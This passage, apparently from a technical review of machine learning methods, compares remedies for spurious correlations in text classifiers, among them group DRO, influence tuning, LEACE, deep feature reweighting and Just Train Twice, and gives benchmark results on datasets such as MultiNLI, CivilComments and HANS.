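Group DRO trained only on examples from the same region scored 45.3% on the worst group, so leaving out unusual comments does not explain the gain. All the scores are low because the classifier was a linear model on short word sequences, which Chen and colleagues chose so that only the training objective would differ. This experiment does not show whether the gain would also appear in a fine-tuned language model. The second term may also be sensitive to wrong labels, because the method selects the region without using labels, and a mislabelled comment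 in ordinary language could have the highest loss.

Researchers have also applied group DRO to reinforcement learning. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts by how often the model solves them and updates the groups as the model improves. A second set of weights sets how many attempts the model gets at each kind of prompt. Because the groups reflect difficulty rather than a spurious attribute, the method directs training towards hard problems without targeting any particular shortcut.

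## Removing the cue from the model's internal representation

Rebalancing and group DRO change how much each example counts, but the model can still represent the cue. Other methods change the representation, the vector that the encoder (the model without its classification head) passes to the head. If that vector contained no information about the cue, the head couldn't use the cue. But the cue and the label are correlated in the training data, so a vector that reveals the label also reveals something about the cue.

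### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds a second head that learns to predict the cue from the same vector. Between this head and the encoder sits a gradient reversal layer, which passes the vector forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back. The second head gets better at predicting the cue, while each update to the encoder makes the cue harder to predict. In effect, the encoder minimises:

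$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} - \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{cue}}$$

Both losses are cross-entropies, and $\lambda$ sets how much hiding the cue matters.

In TextLen, the two aims conflict. Suppose the encoder has removed the prefix and kept only whether a text is short or long. The second head can still predict the prefix from the length 90% of the time, with a loss of about 0.33. To raise that loss to 0.69, which is chance level, the encoder would have to remove the length too, and the label loss would rise from zero to 0.69. For this simplified encoder, removing the length lowers the total loss once $\lambda$ exceeds about 1.9, and training then reduces label predictions to chance. Han and Tsvetkov, who used adversarial training as their baseline, tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 3 and found 0.3 best.

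### Influence tuning

Han and Tsvetkov's own method starts from the effect that training examples have on one another. If two examples have loss gradients that point in similar directions, a training step on one also lowers the loss on the other. The influence of a training example $z$ on a probing example $z'$ is the cosine of the angle between their gradients:

$$I(z, z') = \frac{\nabla_\theta \ell(z) \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(z')}{\|\nabla_\theta \ell(z)\|\,\|\nabla_\theta \ell(z')\|}$$

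It ranges from −1 to 1. Without the division, a few examples with very large gradients would seem to influence everything.

In TextLen, a long sentence should help the model classify other long sentences, whatever their prefixes. But for one typical long sentence, the average influence of long training sentences with the same prefix was 0.15 higher than that of long training sentences with the other prefix. Han and Tsvetkov call this gap the confound influence difference (CID).

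Influence tuning turns the gap into a loss. The procedure draws a probing example $z'$ from the training set, $k$ examples $A_i$ with the same label and prefix, and $k$ examples $B_i$ with the same label and the other prefix. It then minimises:

$$\mathcal{J} = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} I(A_i, z') - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} I(B_i, z')\right)^2$$

If the two averages are 0.40 and 0.25, the loss is 0.15², or 0.0225. All the examples have the same label, so the model can close the gap without hiding the length, which the adversarial loss would require it to do.

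The new loss is expensive because it depends on gradients, so minimising it takes second derivatives. Let $u$ and $v$ be the gradients for $z$ and $z'$, scaled to length 1, and let $H_z$ and $H_{z'}$ be the matrices of second derivatives of the two losses. Then:

$$\nabla_\theta I = \frac{H_z\,(v - I u)}{\|\nabla_\theta \ell(z)\|} + \frac{H_{z'}\,(u - I v)}{\|\nabla_\theta \ell(z')\|}$$

The vector $v - Iu$ is the part of $v$ perpendicular to $u$, so only the angle between the gradients matters.

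Training alternates between the two losses. On TextLen, a round of influence tuning followed every 50 ordinary steps. Each round consisted of five passes, each using 75 probing examples with five sentences in each comparison group. A round brought the CID close to zero, and the next ordinary steps raised it again, though not to its previous level. Averaged over 40 probing examples, the final CID was 0.035, compared with 0.093 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.019 for a model trained without prefixes.

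### Embedding tuning

A cheaper version measures influence through only a small part of the model. Let $h$ be the vector that BERT passes to its classification head, and $W_y$ the head's row of weights for the correct label $y$. If the model gives that label a probability $p_y$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to this row is:

$$\nabla_{W_y} \ell = (p_y - 1)\, h$$

The factor $p_y - 1$ is a negative number, so the gradient always points in the direction of $-h$. For two examples with the same label, the minus signs cancel and the probabilities drop out of the cosine:

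$$I_{\text{proj}}(z, z') = \frac{h \cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}$$

Influence is now the cosine similarity between two sentence embeddings. The loss $\mathcal{J}$ has the same form as before, and ordinary backpropagation is enough to minimise it. In TextLen, after embedding tuning, a long sentence is on average as similar to long sentences with the other prefix as it is to long sentences with its own prefix.

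### Results with full and partial cue labels

The table gives test accuracy averaged over five runs. MSGS here is the "-ing" verb task, with the opening article as the cue.

| Training | TextLen | MSGS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.00% | 75.33% |
| Adversarial training | 78.44% | 83.41% |
| Influence tuning | 80.48% | 88.23% |
| Embedding tuning | 82.20% | 87.45% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning without the cue | 84.96% | Not tested |

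Embedding tuning recovered about 6 of the 9 points lost to the prefix on TextLen. On MSGS, influence tuning did slightly better than embedding tuning, perhaps because BERT encodes grammar across many layers and embedding tuning measures influence only through the last. Adversarial training gained eight points on MSGS, but this could be chance (p = 0.179). Han and Tsvetkov tested each method for significance only against ordinary fine-tuning, so it is less certain that embedding and influence tuning beat adversarial training than that they beat ordinary fine-tuning.

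All three methods require a label for the cue in each training example they use. Han and Tsvetkov restricted the new methods to a random subset of the training set to find out how many labels they need.

| Examples with cue labels | TextLen, influence | TextLen, embedding | MSGS, influence | MSGS, embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 78.24% | 78.84% | 81.74% | 84.90% |
| 10% | 78.68% | 80.80% | 80.48% | 81.56% |
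| 20% | 80.65% | 80.44% | 83.90% | 81.56% |
| 50% | 80.13% | 81.07% | 93.57% | 82.80% |
| 100% | 80.48% | 82.20% | 88.23% | 87.45% |

Every result beats ordinary fine-tuning. Han and Tsvetkov write that 5% to 20% of the labels is also enough to beat their baselines, but five of the 12 results in that range fall below adversarial training with all the labels. The MSGS results are especially hard to interpret because the training set has only about 15 counterexamples, so a random 5% of it contains fewer than one on average.

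Some runs with partial labels also failed to converge, ending at 50% accuracy on the training set. The averages exclude these runs, so some averages include only three of the five runs. An engineer would at least notice such a failure before deployment, because it shows up in training accuracy.

Han and Tsvetkov cite group DRO but did not compare influence tuning with it, or with subsampling or reweighting, although full cue labels made all three possible. Their experiments therefore show that influence tuning works on two controlled tasks, but not that it uses group labels better than simpler methods do.

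### Keeping words close to their pretrained meaning

Other methods need no cue labels. Chew and colleagues, who had found that "movie" drifted towards words like "disappointing" during fine-tuning, tried to prevent the drift. They reasoned that the pretrained model has never seen the task's labels, so it can't have learned the shortcut. They tested four ways of staying close to it:

- Freeze the pretrained model and train only the classification head.
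- Penalise the cosine distance between each token's new output vector and its original one.
- Penalise the squared change in the weights, $\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2$, where $\theta_0$ are the pretrained weights.
- Freeze the pretrained weights and train a set of added vectors, called continuous prompts, along with the head.

The training data were the same filtered Amazon reviews, with "movie" and "book" as cues, and comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset, filtered so that "people" appeared only in toxic ones. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy both on test data filtered in the same way and on unfiltered texts that contain a cue word.

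| Training | Amazon, filtered | Amazon, unfiltered | Jigsaw, filtered | Jigsaw, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7% | 53.3% | 86.5% | 50.3% |
| Frozen model | 89.5% | 77.3% | 75.3% | 70.3% |
| Penalty on outputs | 92.9% | 85.7% | 78.9% | 73.4% |
| Penalty on weights | 95.3% | 91.3% | 84.8% | 80.9% |
| Continuous prompts | 94.2% | 92.9% | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on unfiltered data | 94.8% | 95.6% | 85.2% | 82.2% |

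The penalty on weights recovered most of the lost accuracy and lowered accuracy on filtered data only slightly. The score that measures how far the neighbours of "movie" have changed in sentiment also fell, from 67.4 to 4.83. For comparison, deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the last layer, scored 88.9% on the unfiltered Amazon texts and 78.0% on the unfiltered Jigsaw texts, even though Chew and colleagues retrained it on unfiltered data.

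These methods preserve what the pretrained model already represents, which may include the cue. A classification head can still use a word such as "Positive." at the start of a sentence if the frozen vector encodes it clearly enough. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that staying close to the pretrained model can't remove a bias learned in pretraining.

### Linear concept erasure

An engineer who knows the cue can remove it directly from the model's internal vectors. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) proves that when the average vector is the same for every value of the cue, and only then, no linear classifier can predict the cue from the vectors better than by giving every input the same answer. Equal averages are enough because, with a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss on a group of inputs with the same cue value is at least its loss at the group's average vector.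 If all the groups share one average, the classifier therefore can't do better than a constant answer.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while moving the vectors as little as possible in mean squared distance. It rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction, removes the directions correlated with the cue, and reverses the rescaling. For a cue with two values, let $\delta$ be the difference between the two average vectors, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix. The three steps then reduce to one subtraction:

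$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

There is no training loop, since all the quantities are averages over the data.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT's vectors for short biographies, where the task was to predict a person's profession and the cue was gender. Erasing gender without refitting the classifier lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%, and reduced the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. A gap can remain because LEACE makes the average vectors for all men and all women equal, which doesn't guarantee that the classifier treats male and female nurses equally.

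The guarantee also covers only linear classifiers. That is enough when LEACE acts on the last layer and a linear head reads the result, but if LEACE acts on an earlier layer, later layers can recover the cue from patterns that a linear classifier misses. Belrose and colleagues therefore also apply it to every layer in turn, fitting each eraser to activations that the previous erasers have changed. They used this method, which they call concept scrubbing, to remove parts of speech from language models, and left narrower concepts to future work.

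### When erasing the cue removes the task

A common objection to erasure is that it also removes information the task needs. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) raises this objection to two older methods, adversarial training and null-space projection. Null-space projection trains a linear classifier to predict the cue, deletes the direction it uses, and repeats until no linear classifier can predict the cue.

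Kumar and colleagues proved that a classifier trained to predict the cue can use task features even when the cue's own features predict it perfectly. The max-margin solution gives weight to any feature that moves the hardest examples further from the boundary, and task features do this when the cue and the label are correlated. Deleting the classifier's direction then damages the task features and leaves part of the cue behind. Repeated deletions can remove everything in the representation.

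In experiments on data including MultiNLI and Twitter posts, null-space projection removed more task information as the correlation between the cue and the task label grew, until the classifier was guessing at random. When Kumar and colleagues started with a classifier that didn't use the cue, projection made it either use the cue or become less accurate. On most datasets, adversarial training left about as much of the cue in the classifier as ordinary training did.

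LEACE avoids the damage from repeated deletions. In a test that removed part-of-speech information from BERT, it deleted 17 dimensions, while null-space projection deleted 360. But the correlation between cue and label still affects it. Suppose a model represents each TextLen sentence by two numbers. The first is the length, scaled so that the class averages are −1 and 1, and the second is −1 for "Negative." and 1 for "Positive." With a majority fraction of 90%, the average pair is (0.8, 1) for sentences that follow "Positive." and (−0.8, −1) for those that follow "Negative."

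LEACE has to delete the direction (0.8, 1) to make these averages equal, which leaves only the first number minus 0.8 times the second. A classifier fitted to that quantity labels a text long if it has at least about 24 words when the prefix is "Positive." and at least about 16 when it is "Negative.", so it uses the prefix in the opposite way to the shortcut. If the lengths follow their bell curves, it correctly classifies about 60% of texts in the majority groups and 99% in the minority groups. Its average on the balanced test is 79%, compared with 89% for length alone and 81% for the rule that exploits the cue.

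More dimensions would not solve this. Suppose a linear score has the same average for both prefixes within each class. Because 90% of texts after "Positive." are long and only 10% after "Negative.", the score's overall averages for the two prefixes differ by 0.8 times the difference between its class averages. Making the prefix averages equal therefore makes the class averages equal too. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that, for any correlated two-valued label and cue, erasure over the whole dataset must either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave the cue readable within the classes.

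*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduced a partial remedy called SPLICE, which removes the same directions as LEACE but keeps the covariance between the vectors and the task label unchanged. Holstege et al. proved that choosing SPLICE over LEACE makes no difference if the engineer then refits a linear classifier without regularisation, so SPLICE would also score 79% in the two-number example.

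The choice does matter when the classifier is regularised or frozen. With regularisation, Holstege and colleagues found that SPLICE had better average and worst-group accuracy than LEACE on biographies and toxic comments as the correlation grew. They also tested Llama 3 8B with its last layer frozen, removing stereotypes about professions while trying to keep the factual gender of words such as "waiter" and "waitress". A one-unit rise in a profession's stereotype score originally multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.98. LEACE reduced the multiplier to 0.88 and SPLICE to 0.82. For factual gender, the multiplier fell from 19.02 to 7.68 with LEACE but only to 13.43 with SPLICE.

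TC-LEACE, a method by He and colleagues, instead erases the differences within each class. In the two-number example, sentences of the same class differ on average only in the second number, so erasing that difference removes the prefix, leaves the length intact, and returns accuracy to 89%. Like group DRO, TC-LEACE requires both the label and the cue for each example used to fit it. On chest X-rays, it recovered most of the task performance that LEACE had lost, but He and colleagues did not test it on text.

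### Penalising the cue during training

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, also compare examples within a class, but throughout training. Their method, SCER, adds two terms to the group DRO loss. SCER computes each group's average embedding. The spurious direction $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$ is the average difference between these embeddings for groups with the same label and different cues. The core direction $\Delta_{\text{core}}$ is the average difference for groups with the same cue and different labels.

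For each direction, SCER measures how strongly the classification head responds to it. With $K$ classes, $\beta_j$ as the head's weights for class $j$ and $\Sigma$ as the covariance of the embeddings, the measure is:

$$S(\Delta) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{\beta_j \cdot \Delta}{\sqrt{\beta_j^\top \Sigma\, \beta_j}}$$

The denominator is the standard deviation of the class's score, so $S$ is the number of standard deviations by which a move along $\Delta$ shifts the score, averaged over the classes. The full loss penalises a response to the cue and rewards a response to the core attribute:

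$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}} + \lambda_{\text{spur}}\, S(\Delta_{\text{spur}}) - \lambda_{\text{core}}\, S(\Delta_{\text{core}})$$

A theorem by Park and colleagues motivates this form. For two classes and two cue values, the worst-group error of a linear classifier is typically $\Phi\big(\tfrac{1}{2}s - \tfrac{1}{2}c\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $s$ and $c$ are the classifier's responses to the spurious and core directions. If $s$ is 1 and $c$ is 3, the error is about 16%, and reducing $s$ to zero lowers it to about 7%.

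The theorem assumes that each group's embeddings are normally distributed with the same covariance, and that the minority groups are almost absent from the training data. It also uses signed differences between the group averages, whereas SCER's published loss takes the absolute value of each coordinate. The direction SCER penalises can therefore differ from the one in the theorem.

Park and colleagues tested SCER on two text datasets with BERT and averaged the results over three runs. LISA, one of their baselines, trains on mixtures of examples from different groups.

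| Method | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.4% | 63.7% | 80.9% | 66.8% |
| Group DRO | 81.8% | 70.6% | 81.1% | 76.0% |
| LISA | 82.7% | 73.7% | 80.3% | 73.3% |
| SCER | 81.7% | 74.0% | 80.4% | 76.8% |

SCER had the highest worst-group accuracy on both datasets, but it led the next-best method by less than a point on each, no more than the variation between runs. Its clearest gain on text was 3.4 points over group DRO on CivilComments. Its advantage over group DRO was much larger on an image task with coloured digits, where one of the four groups was missing from the training data. On that task, SCER scored 59.6% on the worst group and group DRO scored 44.1%.

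## Working with few or no group labels, and how the remedies compare

Group DRO and SCER need a group label for every training example. A short program can supply these labels when the cue is a negation word, but for CivilComments, people had to judge which identities each comment mentions. Several methods reduce this work. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) uses group labels only on a held-out set. Product of experts needs a way to compute the cue, but no hand labelling. Just Train Twice and interpolated learning search a weak model's mistakes for minority examples.

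### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced DFR. They argue that an ERM model usually represents the core attribute well, but its classification head gives the cue too much weight. DFR therefore replaces the head:

1. Fine-tune the whole model with ERM on all the training data, ignoring the groups.
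2. Run the model on a held-out set with group labels, and save the vector that it passes to the head for each example.
3. Keep every example in the smallest group and an equally large random sample of each other group.
4. Discard the old head and fit a new one to the saved vectors with logistic regression.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new random samples, ten times in all, and average the weights.

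If $f(x)$ is the saved vector and $\hat{D}$ the balanced sample, the new head $W$ minimises:

$$\frac{1}{|\hat{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\hat{D}} \ell(W; (f(x), y)) + \lambda \|W\|_1$$

The penalty adds up the absolute values of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This matters because the balanced sample is often small. On Waterbirds, a head with 2,048 inputs was trained on about 500 images, and the penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 87.7% to 92.9%. A held-out fifth of TextLen would contain only 15 sentences from each minority group, so a new head with 768 inputs would be trained on 60 sentences.

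The table gives the results for BERT. The group DRO figures come from earlier papers.

| Training | MultiNLI, average | MultiNLI, worst group | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 82.8% | 65.9% | 92.1% | 55.6% |
| DFR, head fitted to training data | 82.5% | 71.5% | 92.0% | 58.0% |
| DFR, head fitted to held-out data | 82.1% | 74.7% | 87.2% | 70.1% |
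| Group DRO | 81.4% | 77.7% | 88.9% | 69.9% |

DFR matched group DRO on CivilComments and came within three points of it on MultiNLI. The held-out sets were still large, with about 45,000 comments and 82,000 sentence pairs.

Training the new head on the encoder's training data loses much of the gain, especially on CivilComments. The encoder has already fitted those examples, so their vectors differ from those of new examples in the same group. An engineer without a separate labelled set can split the training data. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen (2022) trains the encoder on one part and the head on the other, and reports results that compare well with group DRO on image and text benchmarks.

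### Evidence that the core attribute survives

To find out what ERM models represent, Kirichenko and colleagues trained image networks on versions of Waterbirds with different majority fractions. They tested each network on ordinary images and on images of the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Majority fraction in training | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, grey background |
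|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The networks could recognise the birds almost equally well, whatever the majority fraction. They failed on ordinary images because the background outweighed the bird.

These networks were pretrained on a large image collection, which may partly explain the result. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit as the cue in the top half. When the digit always matched the label, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. A new head could still classify the lower half accurately if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or truck. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, the new head worked well for all three kinds of image.

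For text, the strongest evidence comes from a version of CivilComments in which every toxic training comment mentioned an identity and no non-toxic one did. BERT scored 8.4% on its worst group after ERM. Using DFR to fit a new head to balanced data that included the withheld minority comments raised this to 66.5%. That is better than the 58.0% from the standard training set, where the encoder had already fitted the minority comments. Much of the information the new head used may come from BERT's pretraining, but DFR works the same way regardless of the source.

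### Upweighting the first model's errors

Just Train Twice (JTT) needs no group labels for training. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, start from the observation that a model with limited training tends to fit the majority groups first. They train a model with ERM for a few epochs and collect the training examples it gets wrong, the error set $E$. They then train a second model on all the data, counting each error $\lambda_{\text{up}}$ times:

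$$\lambda_{\text{up}} \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(\theta; (x,y)) + \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(\theta; (x,y))$$

The best settings for both text datasets were two epochs for the first model and a weight of 6. In TextLen, a first model that followed only the prefix would misclassify exactly the 150 minority sentences. Counting each of them six times would lower the majority fraction from 90% to 60%. But BERT eventually fits every TextLen sentence, so training the first model that long would leave the error set empty.

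JTT raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 67.9% to 72.6% on MultiNLI and from 57.4% to 69.3% on CivilComments. Average accuracy fell by 3.8 points on MultiNLI and 1.5 points on CivilComments.

The make-up of the error sets helps explain the difference. On MultiNLI, the worst group was neutral examples with a negation word. The error set contained 67.1% of this group, but the group made up only 2.2% of the set. These figures imply that the first model misclassified about 30% of the training data. Giving the examples in the error set a weight of 6 therefore raises the worst group's share of the total weight only from 1.0% to about 1.7%.

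On CivilComments, the error set contained 96.9% of the toxic comments that mention Christians. It contained similar shares of the toxic comments that mention the other identities, but few harmless comments. The first model had evidently labelled almost every comment harmless, so upweighting its errors nearly balanced the two classes. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the labels alone does about as well as group DRO on this dataset.

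### Training beside a model that sees only the cue

Product of experts uses a cue that the engineer can already compute. A small model predicts the label from the cue alone, and training multiplies its probabilities by those of the main model:

$$\hat{p}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{main}}(y \mid x)\; p_{\text{cue}}(y \mid a)$$

The loss applies to the product, so the main model barely reduces it by repeating what the cue already predicts. After training, the engineer discards the small model.

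In TextLen, the small model would see only the prefix and give that prefix's usual label a probability of 90%. This accounts for the ln 9 in the best rule for the training data, so the main model has to supply only the evidence from length, $0.625(x-20)$, and uses a cutoff of 20 words whichever prefix appears.

This works exactly because length and prefix are unrelated within each class. But a negation word can change the correct answer, so the small model may capture information the main model should learn.

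The product also changes how much each example affects training. At the start, when the main model gives both TextLen labels a probability of 50%, the product gives the correct label a probability of 90% in majority groups and 10% in minority groups. The gradient scales with one minus this probability, so each minority sentence counts nine times as much as a majority one. Reweighting would use the same ratio, and the effect can wear off as it can with reweighting.

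### Mixing in minority examples

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, also use a weak model's errors, but they change the representation of the majority examples instead of the weights. They train TinyBERT, a much smaller version of BERT, with ERM and treat the examples it misclassifies as the minority. For each majority example $x_i$ in a batch, they draw a random minority example $x_j$ with the same label and mix the two vectors:

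$$z_i = (1-\lambda)\,f(x_i) + \lambda\, f(x_j), \qquad \lambda \sim \text{Uniform}(0,\, 0.5)$$

The main model then trains on $z_i$ with the original label. Minority examples stay as they are.

Suppose one number in the vector is 1 for "Positive." and −1 for "Negative." Mixing a long majority sentence with a long minority one changes that number from 1 to $1-2\lambda$, which averages 0.5, and the text still counts as long. The cue therefore becomes weaker in the majority groups but keeps its full strength in the minority groups, where it predicts the wrong label.

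The table compares the method with others on BERT, averaged over five runs.

| Method | MultiNLI | HANS | CivilComments, average | CivilComments, minority groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.9% | 62.4% | 85.2% | 63.5% |
| Group DRO | 84.3% | 72.5% | 82.1% | 69.5% |
| Product of experts | 83.8% | 69.7% | 83.8% | 69.6% |
| JTT | 84.1% | 71.8% | 83.9% | 69.9% |
| DFR | 84.4% | 72.3% | 83.7% | 69.8% |
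| Interpolated learning | 84.6% | 75.6% | 84.7% | 73.9% |

Interpolated learning did best on HANS and on the minority groups of CivilComments, and lost almost no average accuracy. Korakakis and colleagues also used it to improve larger text-generating models on HANS, raising the accuracy of GPT-2 large from 70.8% to 77.4% and of the 3-billion-parameter T5 from 78.9% to 84.5%.

A weak model's errors also include mislabelled examples and examples that are hard for other reasons. JTT gives these examples extra weight, and interpolated learning mixes them into correctly labelled ones. An engineer can read a sample of the errors to see how many contradict the suspected cue.

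### The labels that remain

Methods that train without group labels still need them for validation. When Liu and colleagues chose JTT's settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Choosing by average accuracy led to longer training and weaker regularisation, conditions under which upweighting stops working.

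The validation set can be fairly small. On Waterbirds, JTT reached 86.9% with 119 labelled images, but 76.0% with half as many. Liu and colleagues ran these two tests only on images.

DFR uses the same group labels to fit the head and to choose the strength of its penalty. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has group labels for validation should also train on them. Interpolated learning and product of experts need group labels whenever an engineer adjusts the weak model or the mixing strength. For all these methods, the engineer must know which cue to look for when assembling the validation groups.

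### A comparison with automatically found groups

*UNMASK* tests whether a program can replace the hand labels. Its pipeline finds patterns that a model exploits, and the researchers then split the training data by label and by whether each pattern is present. They sampled equally from these groups, pooled the samples, and tried several remedies. These included DFR, which here means retraining only the head, and a variant that retrains the whole model on the same groups. They also tried product of experts and a variant of it that gives extra weight to rare combinations of label and pattern.

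The table gives worst-group accuracy on CivilComments and MultiNLI and overall accuracy on HANS, averaged over three runs.

| Method | CivilComments, BERT | CivilComments, RoBERTa | MultiNLI, BERT | MultiNLI, RoBERTa | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.97% | 55.66% | 62.07% | 71.26% | 52.41% | 74.48% |
| DFR | 71.84% | 72.12% | 37.93% | 70.88% | Not listed | Not listed |
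| DFR, whole model | 67.03% | 71.78% | 68.58% | 73.95% | 56.84% | 76.73% |
| Product of experts | 65.96% | 64.88% | 71.26% | 77.01% | 63.84% | 78.01% |
| Product of experts, weighted | 64.66% | 61.81% | 73.18% | 77.01% | 64.99% | 78.56% |
| SCER | 67.06% | 67.57% | 73.93% | 77.01% | 59.59% | 75.29% |
| LEACE | 65.41% | 64.55% | 35.18% | 71.26% | 57.34% | 71.57% |
| JTT | Not run | Not run | 62.45% | 70.10% | 58.22% | 72.45% |

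On CivilComments, DFR with automatic groups raised BERT's worst-group accuracy by almost 13 points, even though those groups missed two of the eight identities. This brought it to about the level that Kirichenko and colleagues had reached with hand-labelled groups (70.1%).

Some of this gain probably comes from balancing toxic and harmless comments. When the researchers built the groups from the ten single words with the highest PMI, all of them insults, DFR still reached 64.80%. Better patterns didn't help every remedy. Product of experts reached 69.34% with the insult groups and 65.96% with the pipeline's own groups.

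The researchers left JTT out of their CivilComments experiments because BERT's error rate of about 3% produced too few errors for JTT to use. Liu and colleagues had avoided this problem by using a much weaker first model.

### Why DFR failed on MultiNLI

On MultiNLI, the ranking reversed. DFR lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy by 24 points, while SCER and the two versions of product of experts raised it by 9 to 12. The worst group has only 87 examples, so these gains amount to 8 to 10 more correct answers, but DFR's loss of 21 correct answers is too large to be due to chance.

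*UNMASK* attributes the reversal to how the shortcuts are structured. In CivilComments, the identity cues concentrate in the toxic class, and the encoder already separates the two classes well, so a new head only has to change the weights. In MultiNLI, the cues are syntactic patterns spread over three classes, and according to the paper, a linear head on a frozen encoder can't correct for them all. Retraining the whole model on the same groups did raise worst-group accuracy, to 68.58%, which fits this explanation.

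But the explanation can't be complete, because Kirichenko and colleagues reached 74.7% on MultiNLI with a frozen BERT encoder. Both studies measured accuracy on the six groups defined by label and negation. To retrain the head, Kirichenko and colleagues balanced those same six groups using held-out data, while the *UNMASK* experiment balanced groups for nine different patterns using training data. Reusing training data lowered Kirichenko and colleagues' MultiNLI result by only about three points, so the choice of groups probably matters more.

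The penalty may matter too. With the penalty on absolute weights that Kirichenko and colleagues recommend, BERT's overall MultiNLI accuracy in three *UNMASK* runs was 51.5%, 72.1% and 79.7%. *UNMASK* therefore used a penalty on squared weights for its main results. Retraining the head of one encoder on both kinds of groups, with the same penalty, would show which difference is responsible.

DFR's failure would have been easy to miss in a test that measured only reliance on the cue. Removing the patterns from a text changed BERT's predictions 62% less after DFR than before, about the same improvement as from retraining the whole model. A head that becomes less confident in all its predictions also responds less to the cue, so an engineer should check accuracy as well.

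### Results on HANS and with RoBERTa

HANS is a more independent test than the MultiNLI groups, which depend on negation words that the remedies also targeted. SCER used the negation groups directly, and it improved BERT by 7 points on HANS, compared with 12 on MultiNLI. Weighted product of experts had the largest gain on HANS, 12.6 points, and lost no more than 1.2 points on ordinary MultiNLI examples.

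Even so, BERT remained poor at the non-entailed pairs, the hardest part of HANS. Weighted product of experts raised its accuracy from 10% to 55% on the pairs that tested word overlap alone, though that result varied by about 19 points between runs. Accuracy was only 19% when the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise and 35% when it was a complete grammatical unit within the premise, both worse than guessing.

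RoBERTa had less room to improve on these tests because it already scored higher with ERM. Its best improvement was 5.75 points on MultiNLI and 4.08 on HANS, and JTT lowered its HANS accuracy by two points. On CivilComments, however, RoBERTa started below BERT and gained more from DFR, about 16 points. Stronger pretraining therefore helped against the cues in MultiNLI but not against the link between identity and toxicity.

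These scores are hard to compare across studies. BERT with ERM scored 52.4% on HANS here and 62.4% in the experiments of Korakakis and colleagues. That difference is about as large as the ten-point gain in HANS accuracy from DFR in the latter experiments. An engineer choosing between remedies should run ERM and each candidate on the same data with the same amount of tuning.

### Choosing a remedy

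The table lists the main remedies for classifiers, and its second column gives what each needs for training beyond class labels. All of them also need some validation examples with group labels to choose settings and check the result.

| Remedy | Labels needed for training | Cost | When it works | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the cue | None, if a program can find the cue | Very low | The cue has nothing to do with the task | A placeholder can preserve the shortcut |
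| Subsampling | Group of every example | Less than ERM | The smallest group is large enough to learn from | Discards most of the data (96% of MultiNLI) |
| Reweighting | Group of every example | Similar to ERM | Training stops early or has strong regularisation | Wears off once the model fits every example |
| Adding or editing examples | Class labels for the new texts | High by hand, lower with a language model | The new examples are varied | Narrow edits can teach the model to ignore core features |
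| Group DRO | Group of every example | Under 5% more than reweighting | Groups differ in difficulty and training stops early | Wrong labels attract weight; overfitting removes the gain |
| Adversarial training | Cue for every example | One extra head | The cue and label are weakly correlated | Can remove the core attribute along with the cue |
| Influence or embedding tuning | Cue for some or all examples | High for influence, moderate for embedding | Shown on two controlled tasks | Some runs fail to converge |
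| Penalty on changes to the weights | None | Similar to ERM | The pretrained model doesn't already link cue and label | Can't remove a bias learned in pretraining |
| LEACE | Cue for the examples used to fit it | Very low, with no training loop | The cue and label are nearly uncorrelated | Cost BERT about 15 points of MultiNLI accuracy |
| SCER | Group of every example | Group DRO plus group averages | Group labels are reliable | Little better than group DRO on MultiNLI |
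| DFR | Group of each held-out example | ERM plus minutes for a new head | The encoder represents the core attribute | Fell below ERM on MultiNLI with automatic groups |
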